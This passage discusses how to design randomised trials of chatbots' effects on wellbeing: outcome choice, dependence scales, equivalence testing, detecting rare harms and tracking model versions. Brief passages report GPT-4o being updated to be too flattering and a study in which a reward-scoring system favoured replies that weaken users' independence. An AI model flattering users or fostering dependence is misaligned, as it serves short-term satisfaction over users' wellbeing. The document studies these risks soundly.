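Momentary mood can show what happens during a conversation, but it is a poor primary outcome for a trial of whether chatbots improve wellbeing. A later WHO-5 score is more relevant, as long as participants don't fill in the questionnaire straight after a chat, because someone whose mood has just lifted may remember the fortnight it covers more favourably.

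### Outcomes that app trials rarely needed

Unlike a breathing exercise, a chatbot that will discuss anything can advise someone to leave their husband, and it is more likely to replace time with friends. It could affect four further parts of a person's life.

- **Emotional dependence.** People may feel distressed without the chatbot or feel that they need it.
- **Time with other people.** A chatbot may replace company or help a shy person to seek it. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, report that participants in the four-week ChatGPT trial ended it both less lonely and socialising less. Everyone in that trial used ChatGPT, so it may not have caused either change. But a researcher who measured only loneliness would have missed half of the picture.
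- **Professional help.** More visits to a therapist could mean that a chatbot encouraged people to get help or that it made them feel worse. It is clearer to ask how many of the people with serious symptoms sought help.
- **Decisions taken on a chatbot's advice.** In the UK advice trial, about three-quarters of people said they had followed the advice, but that does not show whether they were right to. Researchers could ask every group about major decisions, such as leaving a job or a partner, and later ask whether people regret them. People without a chatbot also make bad decisions, so only the difference between groups is informative.

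### Do dependence questionnaires measure dependence?

Researchers have borrowed many of their questions about dependence on chatbots from other fields. Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence with nine questions from a scale developed for relationships between people. *Emotional Dependence and Narcissism in Couple Relationships* uses a similar scale, on which an average above 2.45 out of 5 identifies someone as dependent on their partner. That cut-off may not work for ChatGPT. Kirk and colleagues also adapted their attachment questions from research on human relationships. One of them is whether people felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts, though being comfortable confiding in someone is normally a good sign.

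Fang and colleagues measured problematic use with the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which follows addiction research more closely and covers preoccupation, loss of control and trouble in daily life. In *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, Vasiliu (2026) found at least seven questionnaires on problematic chatbot use, all in early validation, and warned against treating heavy but harmless use as an illness.

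The terms used for outcomes can also be ambiguous. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 studies in which "dependence" could mean addiction, relying on AI for one's work or an emotional bond. Two trials could therefore both report that a chatbot increased dependence when they had measured different things.

Some scales count a benefit as a symptom. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) lists "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone" as a sign of relationship dependency. A chatbot that relieved loneliness would therefore raise people's dependence scores. Questions written for AI can measure dependence more accurately. The scale in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) includes questions about sadness and anxiety at the thought of losing the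 connection, although seeing the AI as an emotional companion also adds to the score.

Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, compared existing dependence scales with people's own judgement. They surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who said they felt dependent still tended to disagree with the statements on the scales. When asked whether they were emotionally dependent on chatbots, both these 74 and the other respondents typically gave the lowest possible answer.

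The scales may be accurate for these people. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship or similar reasons. Most described turning to AI before trying to think for themselves, or handing over their schoolwork and decisions, which is a different problem from missing a confidant. Those who felt more dependent agreed more with several of the statements (correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5), so the scales have some value, but they shouldn't be the only measure of whether a chatbot has become a problem.

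Participants' behaviour gives some support to the single question about sadness that Kirk and colleagues used. People who chose to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end scored 65.6 out of 100 for sadness, compared with 35.9 for those who left at once. This suggests that the question measures attachment, but it does not show that the attachment was harmful.

Dependence is also hard to measure at the start of a trial, because people cannot say how much they would miss a chatbot they have never used. In the ChatGPT trial, which 981 of 2,539 recruits completed, participants first answered the dependence questions after a week of use. If an engaging voice had made people dependent within days, a comparison starting from those scores would not have shown it. A comparison group without a chatbot cannot meaningfully answer such questions. Researchers can still compare the groups by also asking everyone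 about consequences, such as lost sleep, neglected work or cancelled plans.

### Choosing the smallest effect worth caring about

A large enough trial can detect a difference too small to matter. Researchers therefore need to decide before the trial on the **smallest effect of interest**, the smallest difference that would change someone's decision.

One method is to estimate the smallest change in score that matters to a person. For the WHO-5, researchers often use 10 points (0.43 SD in the German survey), as in *Web-Based Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Well-being* and *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being*. But this threshold applies to one person's change and is too strict for a difference between two groups' averages. An average gain of 2.3 points, or 0.10 SD, could mean that 23% of people gained 10 points and the rest did not change.

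A better method starts with the decision being made and how much money or time each option would take. If 20% of people would have improved anyway, a benefit of 0.10 SD raises the share to about 23%, or one extra person in every 34. A health service would probably not pay for weekly sessions with a therapist for that benefit, but a company choosing between two equally cheap versions of a chatbot with a hundred million users should care about it. Someone deciding whether to confide in ChatGPT for ten minutes every weekday has to weigh the benefit against more than three hours a month that they could spend with a friend.

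For a free product in wide use, 0.10 SD seems a reasonable threshold, though others could defend 0.05 or 0.20. Researchers may also want a stricter limit for harm than for benefit. They must choose the thresholds before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick one just outside the interval they found.

### How to show that a difference is negligible

A result that is not statistically significant does not always rule out a large effect. In a trial of 100 people, with 50 in each group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.4 standard deviations (SD) on either side of the estimate. If the two groups have equal average scores, the interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.4 SD. The chatbot could then be more beneficial than the average mental health app, or it could cause harm of up to 0.4 SD.

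**Equivalence testing** reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the difference is large enough to matter and testing whether the data rule this out in both directions. To show equivalence, the whole confidence interval has to lie inside limits the researchers chose, for example −0.10 to 0.10 SD. The standard test uses a 90% interval, so requiring the 95% interval to fit is slightly stricter.

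The table applies a limit of 0.10 SD to three results from Kirk and colleagues, to a trial of the wellbeing app Foundations that Schwartz and colleagues reviewed, and to the invented trial of 100 people. Kirk and colleagues did not set this limit in advance, so their rows only illustrate the reasoning.

| Comparison | Difference in SD (95% interval) | Rules out zero? | Rules out a benefit of 0.10 SD? |
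|---|---|---|---|
| Friendlier or colder chatbot, emotional health | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) | No | Yes |
| Friendlier or colder chatbot, social health | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) | No | Not quite |
| Emotional or political talk, emotional health | −0.06 (−0.11 to −0.01) | Yes | Yes |
| Foundations or waitlist, wellbeing | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.22) | Yes | No |
| Invented trial of 100 people | 0.00 (−0.4 to 0.4) | No | No |

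The first and last rows have the same estimate, but only the first has an interval narrow enough to rule out a benefit of 0.10 SD. In the third row, emotional talk was significantly worse than political talk, but the difference may be too small to matter.

Ruling out small effects takes many people. If the true difference is zero, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence is roughly

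*n* = 17.1 / *m*²

where *m* is the limit in SDs. A limit of 0.10 requires about 1,710 people per group, and a limit of 0.20 about 430. Adjusting for starting scores can reduce these numbers considerably. If starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.7, about 870 people per group are enough for a limit of 0.10. Kirk and colleagues had about 800 people on each side of their main comparison. Without such an adjustment, their interval would have been about twice as wide.

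### Counting the people who get worse

An average difference of zero can hide serious harm. If a chatbot raises the WHO-5 scores of 90 people by 2 points each and lowers those of 10 people by 18 points each, the average does not change. Researchers also need to count how many people deteriorate in each group.

One way is to count **reliable changes**, like those in the mindfulness data described earlier. The threshold depends on the questionnaire's measurement error:

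reliable change = 1.96 × SD × √(2 × (1 − *r*))

Here *r* is the questionnaire's reliability, which would be 1 if it had no measurement error. For the WHO-5 in the German survey, the SD is 23 and *r* is 0.95, so the threshold is about 14 points. Scores move in steps of four, so a person's score would have to fall by at least 16 points to pass it.

The threshold depends heavily on the choice of *r*. The value of 0.95 measures how closely the five answers agree on a single day. If researchers instead used a correlation of 0.7 between scores some weeks apart, the threshold would rise to about 35 points and far fewer people would count as worse. That would treat real ups and downs in people's lives as measurement error. The lower threshold will count some people as worse when they only had a bad fortnight, but this should happen equally often in both groups.

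The PHQ-9 threshold in the German data is four points. Only 27% of that sample scored high enough to improve by four points, while almost anyone could have worsened by that much. Reporting that more people got worse than got better would therefore be misleading without a comparison group.

Another way is to count how many people who started below a clinical cut-off, such as 10 on the PHQ-9, later score at or above it. This is easy to understand, but it includes a person who moves from 9 to 10 and leaves out one who moves from 11 to 20. Also requiring people to worsen by at least four points removes the trivial cases. It would still leave out the second person, so reliable change needs its own count among all participants.

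Some people cross the cut-off in any group, as in the UK advice trial, so researchers have to compare rates between groups. Suppose 8% of a chatbot group and 6% of a comparison group cross it, with 1,000 people in each. The difference is two percentage points, or one extra person in 50, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 4.2 points. A trial would need about 2,550 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Even equal rates would show only no net increase, since a chatbot could push some people over the cut-off and keep others below it.

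### A defensible set of outcomes

For a trial of everyday chatbot use among the general public, researchers could preregister the following:

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| One primary outcome | Average WHO-5 score in each group |
| One follow-up date | Eight weeks after random assignment, on a day without a study conversation |
| Smallest effect of interest | 0.10 SD, or about 2.3 points, in either direction |
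| Named harm outcomes | A fall of 16 points or more on the WHO-5; crossing 10 on the PHQ-9 with a rise of at least four points; less time with other people; distress without the chatbot together with lost sleep or neglected work; serious symptoms without professional help; major decisions that people regret |

Researchers should report every harm outcome, whatever the result. The primary outcome should depend on the trial's purpose. For example, a loneliness scale would suit a companion chatbot tested on lonely people, and the PHQ-9 would suit a purpose-built chatbot tested on people with depression. Researchers should also consider harms when choosing the trial's size, because about 870 people per group may be enough to measure the average effect on wellbeing but far too few to detect one extra case of deterioration in every 50 users.

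## What can a randomised trial not show?

Even a trial with well-chosen outcomes can miss a harm that affects one user in 10,000. It also provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day. The company may withdraw the model soon after the trial ends. Other kinds of evidence can partly fill these gaps, but most lack the protection of random assignment.

### How rare can a harm be before a trial misses it?

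Suppose 2,300 people use a chatbot in a trial, about as many as in the UK advice trial, and none of them has a psychotic episode. The true rate could still be as high as 1 in 770. If the rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* participants escape the harm is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a harm occurs at a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* participants falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one case. Statisticians call this the **rule of three**.

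| Chatbot users in the trial | Highest rate consistent with no cases | Chance of at least one case if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | 1 in 30 | 1% |
| 2,300 | 1 in 770 | 21% |
| 6,200 | 1 in 2,070 | 46% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 95% |

The third row is about the size of the chatbot group in a recent French trial. According to Fortune (2026), half of its 12,365 participants held personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days, while the rest carried on as normal. The conversations may have left people lonelier. A trial this large can measure such an average effect precisely, but it has less than a 50% chance of including even one case of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 users. Among a billion users, that harm would affect 100,000.

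A single crisis during a trial would not show that the chatbot caused it, because rare crises also happen to people who don't use chatbots. If a crisis normally affects 1 person in 10,000 during the trial and the chatbot doubles that rate, researchers would need about 235,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

A short trial can also miss rare harms. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of 6,000 patients who take a drug for six months, or 3,000 years of use in total. If none of them has liver failure, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 per year. If the normal rate is 1 in 100,000, the researchers have ruled out only increases of more than a hundredfold. If 2,000 people use a chatbot for four weeks, their use adds up to about 150 years, so even if none of them has a particular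 harm, its yearly rate could still be as high as 1 in 50.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harms before reading anything into a count of zero.

Pooling trials makes rare harms easier to detect, and drug researchers have used it to study suicidal thoughts in people taking antidepressants. With ten trials of 3,000 chatbot users each, researchers would probably find at least one case of a 1-in-10,000 harm, as long as they checked for it in all ten.

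### People in crisis

Larger trials do not help detect harm to people who never take part. Researchers usually exclude people in crisis for ethical reasons. Suppose 1% of users are in crisis, and a chatbot seriously harms one in a hundred of them and nobody else. The chatbot would then harm 1 in 10,000 users overall, but a trial that excluded people in crisis would find no cases even with a million participants.

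Researchers can test how a chatbot responds to a crisis without putting anyone at risk. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) sent scripted messages to three OpenAI models in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios, including one in which a minor discloses self-harm. Another AI system scored the 2,100 replies. In the early part of the self-harm scenario, GPT-4o scored 3.6 out of 10 for detecting the crisis. GPT-5-mini, a newer and smaller model, never fell below 7.8.

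Such tests can reveal a dangerous flaw before it affects a real person, but they measure the chatbot's replies, not what happens to people afterwards. A scripted user also cannot become angry, stop typing or take bad advice. Scoring is another weakness, because Keeman and Keeman, of the company Keido Labs, cite research in which apologetic wording strongly swayed AI judges' safety ratings.

### What drug safety monitoring can teach

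Drug regulators do not expect trials to find every harm, so after a drug goes on sale they collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies. Researchers can divide the number of reports of a problem by the estimated number of users and compare the result with how often the problem occurs in similar people who don't take the drug.

Hammad and colleagues warn that this is only a rough guide. Many people never report their side effects, while news coverage or a lawsuit can prompt a surge in reports. The number of users is also uncertain, because researchers often estimate it from sales.

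Chatbot companies have better information on that last point, since they know how many people use each model and for how long. But no doctor prescribes ChatGPT, so a psychiatrist who treats a patient in crisis may never ask about it. General-purpose chatbots also usually fall outside medical device rules.

OpenAI has received some warnings informally. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe emails that the company's leaders received in March 2025. The senders believed that ChatGPT knew them better than anyone else did and could explain secrets of the cosmos.

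Emails like these are a good reason to investigate, but they cannot show how common the problem is or what caused it. If 1 person in 10,000 has some kind of crisis each month anyway, 100,000 of a billion users will have one every month even if chatbots are harmless, and many of them will have talked to a chatbot beforehand.

### What usage records show about heavy users

Most people in the MIT and OpenAI trial used ChatGPT for little more than the required five minutes a day. They may have little in common with people who choose to talk to it for three hours every night.

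OpenAI can study the second group through its own records. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers on more than three million ChatGPT conversations to look for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. They followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode over three months. For the majority of these users, most kinds of cue appeared in fewer than 1% of conversations, if at all. The cues appeared regularly for the top tenth of users, and in more than half of conversations for a few.

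Averages can therefore hide the people of most concern. Even in a trial with 981 participants, the top tenth is only about 98 people.

Most heavy users' conversations with ChatGPT became less emotional or hardly changed over time, while those of a small group became more emotional. Phang and colleagues could not tell from the records whether ChatGPT or events in people's lives had caused these trends. Some of the decline may be regression to the mean, because people entered the study on a day when they were among the 1,000 most active voice users.

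Comparing groups of users can mislead even more. In a separate sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice as in text, probably because people who wanted an emotional conversation were more likely to choose voice. When the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, those with voice did not clearly show more emotional cues.

### Reddit users before and after Replika

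Outside researchers rarely have access to companies' records, so some study what users post in public. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, analysed the Reddit posts of 1,984 Replika users from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika community. They matched these users with others who had posted on Reddit in similar ways but discussed assistants such as ChatGPT, voice assistants such as Alexa, or no AI assistants at all.

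The researchers then used a **difference-in-differences** analysis, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among Replika users. If the share of posts expressing loneliness rose from 1.0% to 1.8% among Replika users and from 1.0% to 1.3% in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 percentage points.

The estimates for loneliness were between 0.44 and 0.58 percentage points, or roughly one extra post in every 200. For suicidal thoughts they were between 0.61 and 1.39 points. The paper also reports that expressions of loneliness were 63% to 106% more common among Replika users than in the comparison groups. These relative figures sound much more alarming because such posts are rare, so a small absolute difference can be a large relative one.

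Replika may not have caused these changes. Matching people on a year of posts cannot account for a bereavement last week that both led someone to install Replika and made them lonelier. Drug researchers call this **confounding by indication**. For example, people with severe depression are more likely both to take antidepressants and to have suicidal thoughts, so the drugs may seem to cause the thoughts.

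The program that identified lonely posts was about 90% accurate in tests, so its errors could easily be larger than an effect of half a percentage point. If the analysis included posts about Replika, joining a forum where people discuss loneliness could also have raised the count of lonely posts.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot establish causation. They argue that randomly assigning people to a companion chatbot would be impractical and unethical, but Guingrich and Graziano did so for three weeks. Randomly assigning people for a year, or assigning people who are already very lonely, would be much harder to justify.

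### Following people for a year

Surveys that question the same people repeatedly can at least show which change came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed adults in four Western countries for 12 months (2,149 people, according to PsyPost).

People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The evidence that chatbots make people lonelier is therefore weaker than the evidence that feeling disconnected leads people to use chatbots. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

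The order of events also does not prove that one caused the other, since a failing marriage could lead someone to confide in a chatbot first and become lonely later.

Participants also drop out of long studies. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) linked sustained use of companion chatbots with lower wellbeing among users of Character.AI. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, 439 (37%) answered the second, about a year later. The researchers applied a statistical correction for the missing answers.

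The best way to study heavy use is to randomise people who already use chatbots heavily. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, which paid people to give up AI assistants, those who reported more daily use did not benefit more from stopping. This is weak evidence about people who confide in a chatbot for hours, because most participants used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks. A company could run a closer test by sending reminders to take a break to a random selection of the people who talk to its chatbot for more than two hours a day. That would be easier to defend ethically than assigning anyone to heavy use.

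### What happened to GPT-4o?

Luettgau and colleagues ran the UK advice trial with GPT-4o in July 2025. On 7 August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. The table draws on Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, and on OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

| Date | What changed in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI launched GPT-4o |
| April 2025 | OpenAI reversed an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering |
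| August 2025 | OpenAI removed GPT-4o, then restored it after users protested |
| September 2025 | OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, apart from some custom versions for organisations |
| 3 April 2026 | Those organisations lost access too |

Shortly before retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could be several hundred thousand people.

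Readers therefore can't tell from the name "GPT-4o" exactly what participants talked to. A trial in April 2025 might have tested an unusually flattering version. In a trial that September, a different model might have answered the very conversations the researchers wanted to study.

Researchers cannot easily go back and test an earlier version of a chatbot. OpenAI kept dated copies of some versions for software developers, but Wu reports that the most recent dated copy of GPT-4o is from November 2024. But anyone can download Llama 3.1, which Kirk and colleagues used, so other researchers could repeat that trial with the same model years later, even though newer models perform better.

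### What does a trial need to fix and record?

The model's version is only part of what shapes a conversation.

| What to record | How a change could affect the result |
|---|---|
| Exact version and dates of use | An update may make the chatbot warmer or more flattering |
| System prompt (the hidden instructions) | The chatbot may give more advice or express more emotion |
| Memory and personal settings | Some people may get a more familiar partner than others |
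| Filters and switching between models | Distressed people may get different replies from everyone else |
| Text or voice | A different model may produce the replies |

The last row applies to the MIT and OpenAI trial. According to OpenAI's page on GPT-4o's retirement, ChatGPT's voice mode uses a different model from text. If that was already true during the trial, the researchers were comparing two models as well as two ways of communicating. Participants assigned to voice could also use text, because the researchers had no way to block it.

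The researchers could control much more by connecting a fixed version to their own website, but participants would then lose features of the live product, such as its usual memory. A fixed version is better for testing one ingredient, and the live product is better for finding out what ordinary users experience. Under CONSORT-AI, trial reports should already state the version, but if the trial uses a live product, readers also need a log of every change made during the trial.

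If a developer updates a chatbot halfway through a trial, the result will be an average over two products. The comparison with a group without a chatbot is still fair, because random assignment keeps the groups alike. But if the old version helped by 0.2 SD, the new one harmed by 0.2 SD and participants used each for half the time, the trial could find no effect.

### Which findings might outlast a version?

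Findings about how people respond to a common feature of chatbots are more likely to last than findings about one model's mistakes. The clearest evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, who ran an experiment with GPT-4o on how people choose between human and AI support, then repeated it with Claude Opus 4.6.

In the combined results, a five-minute conversation affected whether people would choose an AI or a human stranger for future emotional support. Of those assigned to an AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a human. Kirk and colleagues found something similar with Llama. People who had talked about emotional matters for a month were keener on AI companionship than those who had talked about politics. Because the pattern appears with three different models, it is less likely to be specific to one of them.

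Safety results may go out of date faster. Keeman and Keeman report that the average score for detecting a crisis rose from 8.4 out of 10 for GPT-4o to 9.2 for GPT-5-mini, while the average score for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.7 to 9.3. Someone who judged GPT-5-mini by the GPT-4o results would overestimate its risk of missing a crisis and underestimate its risk of giving unsafe advice.

The models' empathy scores were almost identical, at about 8.8 each, although many users had complained that the newer models felt cold. Keeman and Keeman conclude that empathy had not changed. But half the scores were 9 or higher, which left little room for differences, and no users rated the conversations. OpenAI acknowledged that some users preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

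### Adding new versions to a running trial

A conventional trial may finish after the chatbot it tests is no longer available. In a **platform trial**, researchers agree on one set of rules and outcomes, then add new treatments and drop old ones while the trial continues. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested a series of COVID-19 treatments this way.

Researchers could keep recruiting people to one comparison group and add each major version of a chatbot to the trial as it is released. With 870 people per group, testing three versions in separate trials takes 5,220 people, while testing them against a shared comparison group takes 3,480. But if the comparison group happens to do unusually well, all three versions will look worse than they are.

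Researchers also have to compare each version with people in the comparison group who joined at the same time. Suppose people in that group average 62 points on the WHO-5 if they joined in winter and 66 if they joined in summer. People given a useless version added in summer would also average 66. If equal numbers joined the comparison group in each season, its overall average would be 64, and the useless version would appear to help by 2 points, or about 0.09 SD. That apparent effect disappears when the comparison includes only people who joined in summer.

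Even a trial with this design may not finish before the model it tests is withdrawn. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after releasing it. With eight weeks of follow-up, researchers would have had about two months to recruit everyone if participants were to use the same version throughout.

### Experiments inside companies

Companies could run much larger and faster experiments than universities. A company can release a new model to randomly chosen users first and compare them with users who are still waiting. It can also keep a small random group on the old version for months, which is called a **long-term holdout**. At a company with 100 million users, a 1% holdout would contain a million people, enough to study fairly rare harms.

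*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) treats the sudden switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 as a natural experiment. OpenAI chose the date, so the users who switched were not just those who wanted to. But everyone lost the default model at once, so no comparable group kept it. The paper recommends gradual changes to reduce users' distress. If companies moved users to the new model in random order, they could also measure the effects of the change.

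Holdouts compare a new version of a chatbot with an old one, so they cannot show whether either is better than no chatbot. Wellbeing is also hard to measure without a questionnaire. If only 5% of users answer, and the new model changes which users answer, the result will be biased. Including a million users will narrow the margin of error but won't remove that bias.

Short experiments can also reward the wrong thing. The Decoder reports that in a study by Anthropic, a system that scores replies for training sometimes gave higher scores to replies that could weaken users' independence. The researchers warned that such systems may learn what satisfies people in the short term and miss long-term effects. A company that judges a new model by a week of thumbs-up ratings could make the same mistake.

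Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about experiments on their emotional wellbeing and opt in to them. People who opt in may differ from those who don't, so the results may not apply to all users. A company can still randomise the volunteers and report how many people refused.

OpenAI's trial with MIT, which used paid recruits with special accounts, is the main published experiment of this kind from a leading laboratory. No laboratory appears to have published a long-term holdout that measured wellbeing, although companies may have run some privately. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* gave OpenAI credit for funding and publishing research that raised concerns about heavy use. That openness is valuable, but readers cannot know which other results a company has left unpublished.

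To trust a company's experiment, outsiders would need a plan published before it began that states the primary outcome and the date of the final measurement. Independent researchers would need the assignment records, the response rates in each group, the log of model changes and the right to publish without the company's approval. OpenAI has released the instructions for its emotion classifiers, so anyone can test the classifiers on other conversations, but that does not let outsiders check what OpenAI found in its own three million conversations.
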